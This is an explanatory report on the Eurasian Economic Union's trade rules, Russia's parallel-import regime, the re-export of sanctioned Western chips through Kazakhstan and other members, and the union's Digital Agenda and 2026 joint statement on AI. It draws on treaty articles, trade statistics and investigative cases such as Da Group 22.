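# The Eurasian Economic Union: digital agenda, AI cooperation and the re-export of sanctioned chips to Russia

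## How open borders and parallel imports let sanctioned goods reach Russia

The Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU) is a customs union and common market of five former Soviet republics: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. The leaders of Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed its founding treaty in May 2014, and it took effect on 1 January 2015. Armenia joined a day later and Kyrgyzstan that August, according to the encyclopedia article *Eurasian Economic Union*. The five countries have about 186 million people. In 2024 they traded $97.7 billion of goods with one another and $794.5 billion with other countries, according to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *Social and Economic Development over 10 Years of EAEU Membership*.

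After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the US, the UK and Japan banned exports to Russia of chips and many other dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Western firms could still sell most of these goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs territory with Russia.

### What the union decides and what its members keep

The Treaty on the Eurasian Economic Union sets up four bodies. The heads of state meet at least once a year in the Supreme Eurasian Economic Council, which decides strategy, and the heads of government meet in an Intergovernmental Council. The Eurasian Economic Commission, in Moscow, is the permanent executive, which drafts and administers common rules, and a court sits in Minsk. Both councils and the Commission's upper tier decide only by consensus. The Commission's lower tier, the Collegium, can act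 by a two-thirds majority, except on sensitive issues listed by the heads of state (Articles 13, 17 and 18). Any one government can therefore block a politically important decision.

The members jointly set the external tariff (Article 42), customs rules (Article 32), and bans, quotas and licences in trade with outsiders (Article 46). Each may also adopt its own non-tariff measures towards outsiders (Article 47). The treaty creates no common sanctions policy. Its closest provision is Article 39, under which the Commission monitors restrictions that other countries place on members and holds consultations about them. Sanctions and export controls remain national decisions, and no member has to apply a Western export ban.

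A common export ban under Article 46 would not stop chips from reaching Russia through other members, because it covers trade with non-members and Russia is a member. The relevant clause is Article 29, which lets a member restrict trade with another member to protect its own defence and security or to carry out international obligations, provided the measure is not unjustifiable discrimination or a hidden trade barrier. A government that wanted to stop chips from moving on to Russia could try the security ground. The international obligations ground looks weaker, because an EU regulation places no such obligation on Kazakhstan.

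### From the outer border to a buyer in Moscow

Article 25 of the EAEU Treaty lets goods move between members without customs declarations, and Article 28 rules out duties and non-tariff measures between them, with exceptions for both. In practice, an importer declares a consignment once, to customs in the member state that receives it, and pays the common tariff. The members share the revenue (Article 26). Once cleared, the goods are in free circulation, and their owner can send them to Russia by road or rail without further customs clearance.

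Article 42 of the treaty lets a country that joined later charge lower duties on certain imports, but it has to keep those goods on its own territory or collect the rest of the duty before they leave. There is no such rule for goods under foreign sanctions.

In a hypothetical case, a distributor in Germany sells a box of microcontrollers (small processors that each run a single device) to a trading company in Almaty, Kazakhstan, and ships it by air. The sale produces a contract, an invoice and an air waybill. The distributor also files an export declaration with German customs, listing the type of goods, their value, the buyer and the destination. All of these documents show a buyer or destination in Kazakhstan.

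The trading company files an import declaration in Almaty, so Kazakh customs officers know that the box has arrived and who owns it. German officials learn this only if Kazakhstan answers a request for information. A week later the company sells the box to a firm in Moscow. The sale requires a contract, an invoice, a road waybill and tax filings in both countries, but no customs declaration. Only the two traders, their banks, the haulier and the two tax authorities can see the Russian buyer's name, and none of them reports to Germany, where the records still show a sale to Kazakhstan.

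This is re-export, in which an intermediary imports the goods and sells them on without substantial processing. In false transit, the same box never reaches Kazakhstan. The usual road from the EU to Kazakhstan crosses Russia, so a lorry carrying the box can enter Russia with papers that name a Kazakh destination and unload in Russia instead. Kazakh customs never records the box, and the buyer named on the papers may never have handled it. If Kazakhstan tightened its own border controls, it could catch re-export but would still miss false transit.

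### Parallel imports

Foreign chips entering Russia face obstacles in both customs law and trademark law. Once a brand owner has sold an item, its right to control resale ends, or is "exhausted", but countries differ on where that first sale must happen. Under the union's rule of regional exhaustion, only a first sale inside the union with the owner's consent counts. A microcontroller that its maker sold in Germany would still need the maker's permission to enter the Russian market, whichever member's border it crossed.

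The Russian government set this rule aside for selected goods on 29 March 2022. *Decision of the Government of the Russian Federation No. 506* (2022), recorded by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, allowed the Ministry of Industry and Trade to name goods that would lose the protection of Articles 1359(6) and 1487 of the Civil Code, which cover regional exhaustion. The decree was based on a federal law of 8 March 2022. WIPO now marks it as repealed, but the regime continues. Law360, a legal news service, noted that the decree did not adopt international exhaustion in general, which would have required amending the Civil Code.

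The ministry's first list took effect on 7 May 2022. According to the patent firm Sojuzpatent's *Parallel Import for Selected Products Allowed as of May 7, 2022* (2022), importers of listed goods who bypass official distributors no longer face civil liability. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the exemption covers only genuine products that the brand owner sold, or agreed to have sold, somewhere in the world. The government said it wanted to prevent shortages.

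The decree changes only Russian law. It removes a claim that a trademark owner could have brought in a Russian court, but a European seller who knowingly supplies banned goods to Russia still breaks the EU's export ban. Parallel imports are not necessarily under sanctions. The first list included car parts and tyres from more than 50 automobile brands and major tyre makers, according to Interfax's *Products of over 50 auto brands included on list for parallel import* (2022).

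The trade grew quickly and then shrank. Interfax (2025), citing customs data, reported that parallel imports passed $20 billion by the end of 2022, after which the customs service stopped publishing figures. Another Interfax report (2025) said the monthly value peaked at $6 billion in December 2023. The total for 2025 was $23.1 billion. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Алиханов оценил объемы параллельного импорта в 2026 году* (2026) that industry minister Anton Alikhanov expected $20.5 billion for 2026, of which $12.2 billion had arrived by the end of July. *Итоги внешней торговли России в 2025 году*, by the economists Кнобель and Фиранчук (2026), puts total Russian imports in 2025 at $279.0 billion, which means parallel imports made up about 8% of the total.

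These figures need some caution because they now come mainly from ministry statements, which do not always agree with earlier data. In TASS's *Russian government extends parallel import mechanism through 2026*, the ministry put the flow at the start of the scheme at $4 billion a month, while customs figures for 2022 work out at a little over $2.5 billion a month. The totals also combine chips with consumer goods, so they do not measure sanctions evasion.

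The ministry's removal of many computers, laptops, servers and storage devices from the list took effect on 27 May 2026. The ministry told TASS that Russian manufacturers make enough substitutes. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Russia continues its steady march toward technological suicide* (2026) describes the change as a ban that also covers Intel processors and SK Hynix memory, and calls the official explanation absurd. "Ban" overstates the change, because the goods can still be imported legally but now need the brand owner's consent, as the trade site CargoClub (2026) explains. For a brand that has left Russia, the effect may still be close to a ban, unless its owner never goes to court.

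In August the Industry and Trade Ministry said it planned no further cuts, according to Российская газета's *Минпромторг* (2026). The legal basis must be renewed every year. On 24 November 2026 the Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed on first reading a bill that would allow parallel imports through 2027, as ПРАЙМ reported in *Госдума приняла в первом чтении проект о продлении антисанкционных полномочий* (2026). The Economy Ministry has proposed keeping the rule even after sanctions end, according to Interfax's *Russian Economy Development Ministry proposes making parallel import permanent mechanism* (2026). A permanent rule would still not cover all goods, and one test under discussion is whether the brand owner does any business in Russia, as Interfax reported in *Parallel import could be made permanent but not for all goods* (2026).

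### Measuring the flow of high-priority goods

Western governments concentrate on a much narrower set of products than the parallel import list covers. These "common high-priority items" are the goods that the EU, the US, the UK and Japan believe Russia's arms makers need most. Their list identifies the goods by customs code and sorts them into four tiers. Tier 1 holds integrated circuits, including processors, memory and the microcontrollers in the example above. Tier 2 covers other electronics, such as communications equipment. Tier 3 covers further electronic parts, as well as mechanical and optical ones, and tier 4 covers machinery for making and testing components.

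Because the codes are international, analysts can look for diversion with mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. The figures below are invented.

| Processors and controllers, $ million | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exports to country K in EU records | 10 | 90 |
| Imports from the EU in country K's records | 11 | 55 |
| Exports to Russia in country K's records | 1 | 45 |

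In 2021 the first two rows nearly match. Country K's figure is slightly higher because import values usually include freight and insurance. In 2023, $35 million of European exports have no matching import, which is what false transit would produce. Country K also appears to be re-exporting goods, since its own sales to Russia rise from $1 million to $45 million while the amount it keeps stays at $10 million.

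Each of these readings can be wrong. A chip made in Malaysia and sold by a German distributor may count as a German export in one set of records and a Malaysian import in the other, which creates a gap even if no goods were diverted. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, so the export and import fall in different years. Resale to Russia at a high markup inflates the last row. Because goods move between union members without a customs declaration, the last row depends on what traders report, and those hiding a sale may not report it.

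Broad product categories add to the problem. Родичев and Зиняков (2025), in *Расхождения в торговой статистике как индикатор теневой торговли*, look for shadow trade in Russian data from 2003 to 2024. Much of their material uses two-digit customs codes, which put microcontrollers in the same group as electric kettles. Mirror statistics are more useful for deciding where to look than for proving what happened to a given shipment, so investigators also trace parts found in weapons.

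The same weakness makes it hard to say what share of Russia's high-priority goods passes through the union, but there is better evidence on the main routes. In February 2026, researchers at the Ifo Institute in Munich found that Türkiye was the leading pass-through for European military goods bound for Russia, and that China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates were other common routes, according to *EU imposes "anti-circumvention" sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia* (Thompson, 2026). None of these is a union member. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine lists Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, the UAE, Türkiye and China as routes for electronics and dual-use goods, and only Kazakhstan belongs to the union. A warring party's intelligence service has its own reasons for naming countries, but both accounts place large routes outside the union.

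The union's members still attract attention out of proportion to their size because goods can cross so easily from them into Russia. Thompson calls Kyrgyzstan an especially attractive route for this reason. When the EU first used its power to ban exports of named goods to an entire third country, it chose Kyrgyzstan.

### Russia's own checks on goods from the union

The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) reports that the value of Russia's parallel imports fell to $20.9 billion in January to November 2025, from $37.9 billion a year earlier, and that officials and analysts attributed the fall to tighter government controls and border disruptions. A report reposted on benborges.xyz as *Russia's parallel imports slump by half amid tighter controls* (2026) places the delays at the border with Kazakhstan. Alikhanov has instead credited Russian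 manufacturing and suppliers in friendly countries. Both explanations could be true, and the import totals don't show how much each contributed.

Article 25 ends routine customs declarations between members, so Russia needs another legal basis for inspecting goods that arrive from them, such as the exceptions in Article 29. The union plans to fill this gap with an electronic traceability system that follows consignments across member states. Russia has little reason to use either inspections or this system to enforce Western bans. It has eased its own import rules when the paperwork threatened to delay foreign electronics. Importers of chips, computers and other devices with encryption functions normally need a notification that the manufacturer requests from a centre of the FSB, the security service. The government has extended a simplified procedure that lets Russian industry associations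 handle the notification instead, according to AK&M's *The Cabinet of Ministers extended the simplified procedure for the import*.

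## The Digital Agenda to 2025 and the 2026 statement on AI

The traceability system is part of the Digital Agenda 2025, the union's programme of joint digital projects and rules. According to the Belarusian president's office in *Session of Supreme Eurasian Economic Council*, the heads of state announced the programme in December 2016 and approved its guidelines at a summit in Sochi the next autumn. The guidelines are in the Supreme Eurasian Economic Council's *Decision No. 12* of 11 October 2017. The leaders wanted faster growth, new industries and a digital market in which goods, services, capital and labour could move freely.

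They named six priorities: tracing goods, online trade, transport corridors, industrial cooperation, an agreement on data exchange, and a system of regulatory "sandboxes". In a sandbox, governments and firms try out new services and rules before adopting them widely. The work was to run in three stages, ending in 2019, 2022 and 2025. The decision includes AI in a list of technologies, next to big data.

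The leaders also agreed that each member would keep control of its national policy on digitalisation and telecommunications, and that the agenda would not interfere with it. A project in a field outside the EAEU Treaty would need an amendment to the treaty or a new agreement.

### How a proposal became a project

Two weeks after the summit, the prime ministers adopted the Eurasian Intergovernmental Council's *Decision No. 4* (2017), which set out a procedure for companies, government bodies and the Commission to submit proposals. A software firm in Minsk, for example, could propose building a shared catalogue of tractor parts for factories in all five countries.

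The firm files a request on the union's web portal. An office inside the Commission, with experts from all the members, has seven working days to check the request against the official criteria and look for similar projects. If the request passes, the Commission gathers a group of officials, companies and researchers, who draft the terms of a feasibility study and work out who will pay for it. The Commission's Council, its upper tier, then decides whether to order the study. The finished study, with a business case and a timetable, goes back to the Council, which can launch the project, reject it or pass it up to the prime ministers or presidents. If the project goes ahead, the firm has a priority right to take part.

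Under *Decision No. 12*, only two members need to be interested for a proposal to reach the study stage, but all five must approve a project. A single government can also stop the study because the Council works by consensus.

The Commission can pay for a study from its research or IT budget, or the firm can pay for its own and submit it with the request. *Decision No. 12* lists possible sources of money for the projects themselves, including public-private partnerships and the Eurasian Development Bank, a regional lender, but does not set a budget.

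### The 10.6% forecast

In 2016 and 2017, the Eurasian Economic Commission and the World Bank studied the agenda's likely effects. According to the Commission's executive summary of their work, the agenda would account for 10.6% of the union's expected GDP growth by 2025. *Decision No. 12* gives the figure as 11%.

This figure is a share of growth, not of GDP. If the union's output were expected to grow from 100 to 130, the agenda would account for 3.2 of the 30 extra units. The Commission also calculated that this was almost twice what the members could gain from national digital programmes alone. National programmes would therefore produce a little over half of the 3.2, and cooperation would add about 1.5.

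The World Bank's *The EAEU 2025 Digital Agenda* compares a scenario in which each country follows its own digital plan with one in which all five also carry out a joint plan. The Bank expected the joint plan to bring extra gains through stronger competition, larger markets and fewer conflicting rules. It estimated the effects of broadband, e-commerce and other factors separately. For cross-border public services, it put the possible savings at more than $200 per user for up to 2.8 million users, or about $560 million.

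The two publications describe the same study but give different results. All the figures below are for the joint scenario.

| Estimated effect, 2018–2025 | Eurasian Economic Commission | World Bank |
|---|---:|---:|
| Broadband access, % of GDP | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| E-commerce, % of GDP | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| International internet traffic, % of GDP | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Removing legal barriers, $ billion | 46.5 | 42.3 |
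| Digital public procurement, $ billion | 16.3 | 1.6 |
| "Open government" services, $ billion | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Cross-border public services, $ billion | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Commission's summary of the study puts the gain from public procurement ten times higher than the other summary does. Given gaps like this, the figure of "10.6%" is more precise than the model can have been.

Nothing measured since then can really test the forecast. The closest to an official assessment is the final report on Strategy 2025, the wider five-year plan that the union's leaders approved in December 2020. They reviewed the report in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 29 May 2026. According to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *Outcome of Strategy 2025 were summarized*, the members' GDP grew by 16.6% over five years, or about 3.1% a year.

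That is probably slower than the researchers expected. The three GDP effects in the Commission's column add up to about 4% of GDP. If the 10.6% is their sum, the model assumed growth of around 37% over eight years, or 4% a year. But slower growth would not refute the forecast, because the agenda could still have accounted for 10.6% of a smaller total. To test it, economists would need to know how much the union would have grown without the agenda, in a period that included a pandemic, a war and sanctions. Participants in a round table at Moscow's Higher School of Economics (2023) noted that the strategy coincided with the pandemic and the recovery from it.

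*Decision No. 12* listed four things to monitor: the digital economy's contribution to GDP, its jobs, its effect on productivity and its share of exports. The Commission's summary of the final report covers none of them.

It is also hard to judge the joint agenda's effect from figures on online trade. Russia's turnover was 5.2 trillion roubles in 2024, according to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *Российская Федерация Социально-экономическое развитие за 10 лет в ЕАЭС*, and Kyrgyzstan's was $202 million in 2023, according to the Commission's brochure on that country. These national totals do not show how much trade crossed borders inside the union, the trade that joint rules could most directly affect. Минаев (2025), in *Основные результаты цифровой трансформации в странах ЕАЭС*, used international indices and data on internet users for 2014 to 2024 and found considerable progress in all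 five countries. The members also ran national programmes in those years, so his findings do not isolate the effect of the joint agenda.

### What the projects delivered

The joint job-search system, "Work Without Borders", is meant to help people find jobs in other member states. World Bank researchers had recommended a similar information system on employment and migration for workers and employers. "Work Without Borders" was operating by the time the leaders received their progress report for 2024, according to the Kazakh government page *Development of Strategic Directions for Eurasian Economic Integration Through 2025* (2025). The page does not give the number of users or people hired, so it is hard to tell whether the system has made much difference.

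Digital transport corridors are meant to replace paper documents and repeated checks along the main freight routes. The Commission reports that the members have approved lists of corridors, agreed on a legal basis for a single customs transit system and started tracking shipments with navigation seals, which are electronic locks that report a vehicle's position. In principle, a seal could expose false transit by showing that a lorry bound for Kazakhstan had ended its journey in Russia, but this would help only if officials acted on the information.

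The corridors still lack a connected information system. In May 2026 Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, called linking the members' systems "a requirement of the time", according to The Astana Times' *EAEU Leaders Endorse AI Development and New Trade Initiatives* (2026). His main example of progress was Smart Cargo, a Kazakh platform.

The 2017 plan for industrial cooperation was to bring firms from different countries and industries together on shared digital platforms. By the end of 2024 the members had agreed on a way to finance joint projects and drawn up an "industrialisation map" of 271 projects worth more than $242.8 billion. The projects average nearly $900 million each, so they look more like factories than software. The shared platforms seem to be largely missing, since the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, was still proposing joint digital platforms for the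 union's manufacturers in May 2026, as The Astana Times reported in *President Tokayev Calls for AI-Driven Integration at Eurasian Economic Forum*.

The traceability system could affect sales like that of the microcontrollers through Almaty more than any other project. A full version would open an electronic record when the box cleared Kazakh customs and update it when the trading company sold the box to Moscow. Customs officers, who now lose track of the box after import, could then follow it to its final sale. German officials could use the record only if a member shared it with them, and *Decision No. 12* gives the system no role in enforcing other countries' sanctions. The Commission's summary of the final report mentions the seals but not tracing goods through to sale.

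Progress on data also looks slow. The Commission's list of achievements does not include the data agreement planned in 2017, and in May 2026 Lukashenko called for a common space for industrial and consumer data. Tokayev told the same forum that the members could cut business costs by recognising one another's digital signatures. A firm in Yerevan needs this recognition for its electronic signature on a contract to be accepted in Almaty. The 2017 guidelines had already called for a cross-border "space of trust" for electronic documents.

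The Commission's integration minister, Daniyar Imanaliev, measured success by the 18 international agreements prepared and about 500 acts approved under Strategy 2025. These figures show that the members can negotiate rules together, but not how many firms or workers use the results.

The World Bank's researchers had warned about this problem at the start. They found that most national digital strategies had no plans, indicators or projects tied to the union, and no investment funding to support them. Governments also gave many IT programmes to state-owned companies that did not coordinate, which left isolated "digitalization islands".

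### Online trade after 2025

Since January 2026 the union has worked from a new Action Plan, which the Commission's Council approved in December 2025. The plan implements the "Eurasian Economic Path" declaration and covers economic integration in general.

The main digital result so far is the Agreement on Electronic Trade in Goods, which the members signed on 7 August 2026 in Cholpon-Ata, Kyrgyzstan. In May, the Commission had already credited Strategy 2025 with creating a legal environment for e-commerce. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Eurasian Intergovernmental Council Meeting Held in Cholpon-Ata* predicts that the agreement will help online trade grow and make it easier for firms to enter other members' markets.

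The Kazakh government put trade between the members at $95 billion in 2025, slightly less than the Commission reported for 2024. The two bodies may count trade differently, but there is no sign of a surge. The Kazakh government expects $102 billion in 2026. It also named the use of AI in the union's shared information system as a priority for the prime ministers.

### The statement on AI

In December 2025, as Kazakhstan prepared to take over the union's rotating chairmanship, Tokayev proposed a joint statement on AI, according to Qazmonitor. Belarus helped draft it. Its deputy communications minister, Anton Alekseev, said in March that his country had useful experience because its National Academy of Sciences had written a model AI law for the Commonwealth of Independent States, a looser group of former Soviet republics. Belarus's communications ministry published his remarks in *В ЕАЭС готовят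 заявление о развитии искусственного интеллекта*.

The leaders adopted the Joint Statement on responsible artificial intelligence development in Astana on 29 May 2026. According to the Kremlin's published text, as quoted by TASS, they support AI that follows "the principles of objectivity, non-discrimination, and ethics". They also want its use in the economy to be inclusive, safe, responsible and "based on decisions adopted by the member nations", which leaves the decisions with the individual governments.

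According to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *EAEU leaders adopted joint statement on responsible AI development*, the Statement also confirms the members' digital sovereignty, meaning each state's control over the data, systems and rules on its territory. It sets guidelines for preventing new barriers in the union's internal market and refers to the UN's principles for responsible AI. It calls for joint projects, exchanges of regulatory experience and cooperation in technology and production.

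Digital sovereignty and an open market can conflict. If Kazakhstan required every medical AI system to keep patient data on Kazakh servers, its officials could defend the rule as digital sovereignty, while a Russian developer could call it a new barrier. Neither TASS nor the Commission mentions any procedure for deciding which principle should take precedence.

The Statement does not appear to be legally binding. Article 6 of the EAEU Treaty lists the sources of the union's law, including treaties and the formal decisions of its bodies, and a joint statement is neither. The Commission calls the document "strategic" and "framework-based". Alekseev called it a foundation and said legislation should follow to settle which technologies the members would introduce and how they would cooperate.

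News reports differ on the statement's contents. Kalak, in *EAEU countries adopted a Statement on Responsible AI Development*, describes a commitment to keep AI from becoming a weapon of mass destruction and a hope for an international AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither appears in the accounts by the Commission and TASS, which deal with AI in the economy. Kalak may have confused the statement's text with the discussions around it, so these claims need caution.

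All five member states backed the Statement on AI. The Commission attributes it to the "Heads of Member States", but Armenia sent its deputy prime minister, Mher Grigoryan, who signed for his country, according to Kalak. Uzbekistan, Cuba and Iran attended as observers, and the Commission does not list them among the parties. At the same summit, four leaders adopted a separate statement about Armenia, according to *EAEU leaders adopt statement on Armenia* (2026). The participants also discussed Armenia's intention to join the European Union that day.

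### Common rules or separate systems

Supporters see the Statement as a basis for common rules. Tokayev said it created "institutional conditions" for a new stage in the union's development. Grigoryan also supported common principles and said that wider use of AI needs a clear legal framework and enough human oversight (*Armenia backs AI development within EAEU*, 2026).

Several leaders proposed joint projects at the Eurasian Economic Forum in Astana, the day before the Statement was adopted. Lukashenko argued that no country can manage every stage of AI development alone. He proposed that the members share AI training data and agree on common standards for certifying AI systems. Kyrgyzstan's president, Sadyr Japarov, called for joint models, data centres and computing capacity. Armenia presented an "AI Virtual Institute" at the forum's technology exhibition, according to its Ministry of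 High-Tech Industry in *The First Deputy Minister Presented the "AI Virtual Institute" Project* (2026).

The union's record gives reasons to doubt these projects. Joint AI models would need shared data, and the members have been trying to agree on data since 2017. Common certification would need regulators in five countries to trust one another's tests, and the presidents are still asking for mutual recognition of digital signatures. The projects would also need money, and the Digital Agenda had no common budget.

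Russia's size is another difficulty. Russia has 146 million people, more than three-quarters of the union's population, so a shared model or data space could easily become a mainly Russian one. This may help explain why the Statement puts so much weight on digital sovereignty. For Lukashenko, independence means software that does not rely on suppliers outside the union, but a smaller member could just as reasonably worry about relying on Russia.

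Kazakhstan is also pursuing AI cooperation outside the Union. It has joined the AI Opportunity Partnership, a joint statement on AI and economic security that its AI minister signed in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. It is also building a "Data Center Valley" in the city of Ekibastuz and has invited foreign technology companies to take part. It plans to open the first 125 megawatts of computing capacity there in June 2027.

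## Kazakhstan and Armenia as routes for chips

Traders in Kazakhstan were already selling ordinary chips to Russia before the country began seeking American companies for its data centres. Kazakh companies exported $245,000 worth of microchips to Russia in 2021 and $18 million worth in 2022, more than 70 times as much, according to official statistics cited in *Kazakhstan Has Become a Pathway for the Supply of Russia’s War Machine* (2023) by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Kazakhstan's own chip imports rose from $35 million to over $75 million in the same year.

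The OEC, an online database of world trade, gives a similar figure of $18.5 million for the rise in Kazakh exports of integrated circuits to Russia between 2021 and 2022. It also shows that Russia was Kazakhstan's largest supplier of chips in 2022, at $12.6 million, so the net flow to Russia was only about $6 million. The chips Kazakhstan sent to Russia may have been quite different from those it received, so diversion could have been much larger than the net figure. But some of the $18.5 million may have been ordinary trade between neighbours.

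Russia imported $617 million of integrated circuits in 2023, according to the OEC. Even the full $18 million that Kazakhstan sold in 2022 equals only about 3% of that. But value is a poor guide to military importance, because many of the parts in a missile cost only a few dollars each.

The OEC reports that Kazakhstan's exports of semiconductor devices to Russia grew by another $6.87 million in 2023, more than its exports to any other country did. This customs category includes solar cells as well as diodes and transistors. The Odessa Journal cites a study that found that Kazakh exports to Russia of the wider group of common high-priority items rose by more than 400% in 2022. Exports of chips alone rose much more steeply, but from almost nothing.

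### From a weapon back to a seller

To find out which chips end up in Russian weapons, Ukrainian specialists take apart missiles and drones that have come down and record the electronics inside. This proves that a Russian arms maker used a certain part, but it doesn't show how the maker got it.

The markings on a chip usually identify the manufacturer and model, and often the batch and date. Many chips carry a four-digit date code, in which 2214 means the fourteenth week of 2022. A chip made in 2019 may have been in a Russian warehouse before the invasion, so it is weak evidence of evasion. One made in late 2022 must have reached Russia after the main export bans, though the code doesn't show which country it passed through. Traders also sometimes relabel chips, which makes the date less reliable.

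With a batch number, the manufacturer can look up the distributor that bought the chips. Later sales are often harder to trace, because distributors split batches and sell to brokers, who sell to other brokers. Investigators then turn to customs records, which can list a seller in Kazakhstan, a buyer in Russia and the type of part. These records rarely include batch numbers, so they can show that a company sold the same model of chip that Ukraine found in a missile, but usually not that it sold that particular chip.

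Company registers and payment records add the names of owners and customers, which can link an intermediary to an arms maker. They do not prove that the original Western seller knew about the link.

Ukraine's military intelligence publishes a database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London and the KSE Institute in Kyiv have used this kind of evidence to study Russia's suppliers. Journalists at the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL combined corporate records with Ukrainian intelligence data on Western electronics from Russian weapons. According to their report, *Electronics for Russian military equipment* (2023), the Kazakh company EltexAlatau sent Russia more than 100 batches of dual-use electronics in one day in December 2022. Kyiv says Russian forces use such electronics in Ukraine.

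The last step, from importer to arms maker, can be the hardest to prove. RFE/RL found a Russian importer in Izhevsk, a centre of the defence industry, that started up less than two months after the invasion. Its director, a karate coach, had worked for a local factory that the US government says develops technology for the Russian military. RFE/RL found no records showing that the importer itself supplied the military.

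### Da Group 22

OCCRP and its Russian partner IStories traced one supply chain from a seller in Stuttgart to a buyer in Moscow. The intermediary was Da Group 22, a company registered in Kazakhstan in March 2022, within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its website advertised electronics assembly in Astana. Kazakh records name Alexander Chernet as its owner and director. An older record names a different man as the founder, so Chernet may have taken the company over.

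The German supplier, Elix-St, belonged to Evgeny and Elena Chernet, a Russian couple who appear to be Alexander's parents. According to German trade data, from 2018 to 2021 Elix-St sold nearly $500,000 of electronic components to Russia and nothing to Kazakhstan. In 2022 and 2023 it sold nothing to Russia but sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth to Da Group 22. The goods included products from Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Infineon and STMicroelectronics, which say they have left Russia or stopped shipping there.

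In January 2023, Da Group 22 received 2,598 microchips from Elix-St, and Stek, a Moscow trading company, received the same number from Da Group 22. Without batch numbers, nobody can prove they were the same chips, but a coincidence seems very unlikely.

Stek imported $4.2 million of electronic components from Kazakhstan in 2022 and 2023. Most of its sales in 2022 went to Set-1, which makes equipment for Russian military and law enforcement bodies, including remote-controlled robots that Russian forces use for demining in occupied Ukraine. However, the matched shipment arrived in 2023, and the sales records identify Stek's main customer only for 2022. The evidence therefore does not show where the 2,598 chips went after Stek, and nobody has recovered any of them from a weapon.

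Lawyers for Elix-St confirmed it had sold components to Da Group 22. They said the buyer had told Elix-St the parts were "for dashcams" and had sometimes supplied end-user certificates, which are signed statements of how a buyer will use the goods. They denied that the Chernets' son owned Da Group 22, and produced the older company record as evidence. If OCCRP is right about the family, Elix-St was unusually well placed to check what its customer was doing. Stek's owner and the head of Set-1 did not answer the reporters' questions. OCCRP's report includes no response from Da Group 22, or from the Kazakh authorities about the case.

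Drones took a similar route. Aspan Arba, a company registered in Kazakhstan in April 2022, sent more than 500 drones that year to a Moscow distributor, Nebesnaya Mekhanika. Company records list Ilya Golberg, who declined to comment, as the owner of both firms. Kazakhstan's digital ministry had licensed Aspan Arba to import more than 18,000 drones worth $45 million from the Dutch subsidiary of DJI, a Chinese manufacturer. Kazakhstan recorded less than $5 million of drone imports in 2022, so the company had probably used only a small part of this allowance. Still, Kazakh officials could see early on from the licences how much one new company hoped to buy.

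### Kazakhstan's response

The Kazakh government says it wants to prevent sanctions evasion. But in February 2023, during a visit by the US secretary of state, foreign minister Mukhtar Tleuberdi called this "very difficult" because of the union's open borders. Kazakhstan has introduced online tracking of goods and export controls on dual-use products. It has not joined the Western sanctions and does not intend to, according to Hronika.kz's *A Kazakh company and several individuals have been added* (2026).

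Kazakhstan can restrict the goods that leave for its neighbours when it has its own reasons. In June 2022 its State Revenue Committee (2022) described the controls that keep lower-duty imports inside the country, as union law requires. If the government wanted to stop sanctioned chips at the same border, it would have to justify this to Russia, a more powerful neighbour.

The committee also said that total trade with Russia from January to May 2022 had changed little from a year earlier. This was weak reassurance, because Kazakhstan exports billions of dollars of goods to Russia each year and $18 million of chips would barely change the total.

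Eric Woods, an export-control specialist at the Middlebury Institute, told OCCRP that Russia can coerce Kazakhstan and that the Kazakh government has limited power to act, even if it wants to. He also doubted that US penalties would deter the smallest traders. A Kazakh company that does no business with the United States has little to lose from them and can charge Russian buyers three times the normal price.

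Before the EU adopted its 16th sanctions package in February 2025, its sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, said that the package might include companies registered in Kazakhstan, but also that the EU was satisfied with the country's cooperation (Zhulmukhametova, *EU Adopts 16th Sanctions Package Against Russia*). This approach lets Brussels punish individual companies while staying on good terms with the government.

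The package did name two Kazakh companies, Kazstanex and MetallStan. Drobny's *Almaty Registered Company Hit with Sanctions* reports that the US Treasury had already accused Kazstanex of shipping European machine tools to Russia. Kazakhstan's trade ministry said the listings would not affect the country's economy, according to Tengrinews.kz's *What is known about Kazakh companies sanctioned by the EU*. That is probably true, and it shows how little pressure a listing puts on the government.

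### The companies listed in 2026

In April 2026 the EU added United Trading Group, an Almaty company, to its sanctions list. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the company bought high-purity hydrogen chloride, which chip factories use to process silicon wafers, from a German firm called UrSeCo and passed it on to a Russian company. The Council says that United Trading Group's founder, Alimzhan Bekov, also represented UrSeCo. If so, he was on both sides of the sale, much as the Chernet family appears to have been.

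United Trading Group was set up on 17 March 2022, according to Todayinfo.kz's *Kazakhstani company hit by EU sanctions*. Fergana's *EU Sanctions Target Kazakh Firms Over Russian Arms Trade* reports that it had one employee, on a minimum salary, but paid far more tax than its payroll would suggest. The sanctions listing freezes any assets it has in the EU and bars European companies from dealing with it. Kazakh media had named it as a possible target more than a year earlier, at the time of the EU's 16th sanctions package, so it had time to prepare.

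The July 2026 package added two more Kazakh companies, TauKZ and KBR-Technologies. EU companies may sell them sensitive goods only in narrowly defined circumstances, but the package does not freeze their assets. The United States had already sanctioned KBR-Technologies in June 2024, and the United Kingdom had sanctioned TauKZ that November, according to The Times of Central Asia's *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package* (2026).

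These delays matter because a trading company is easy to replace. Da Group 22 and United Trading Group both appeared within weeks of the invasion, and neither needed a factory or a large staff. A sanctions listing can stop a European distributor from selling to a named company, but the distributor still has to work out whether a new customer in Almaty belongs to the same people.

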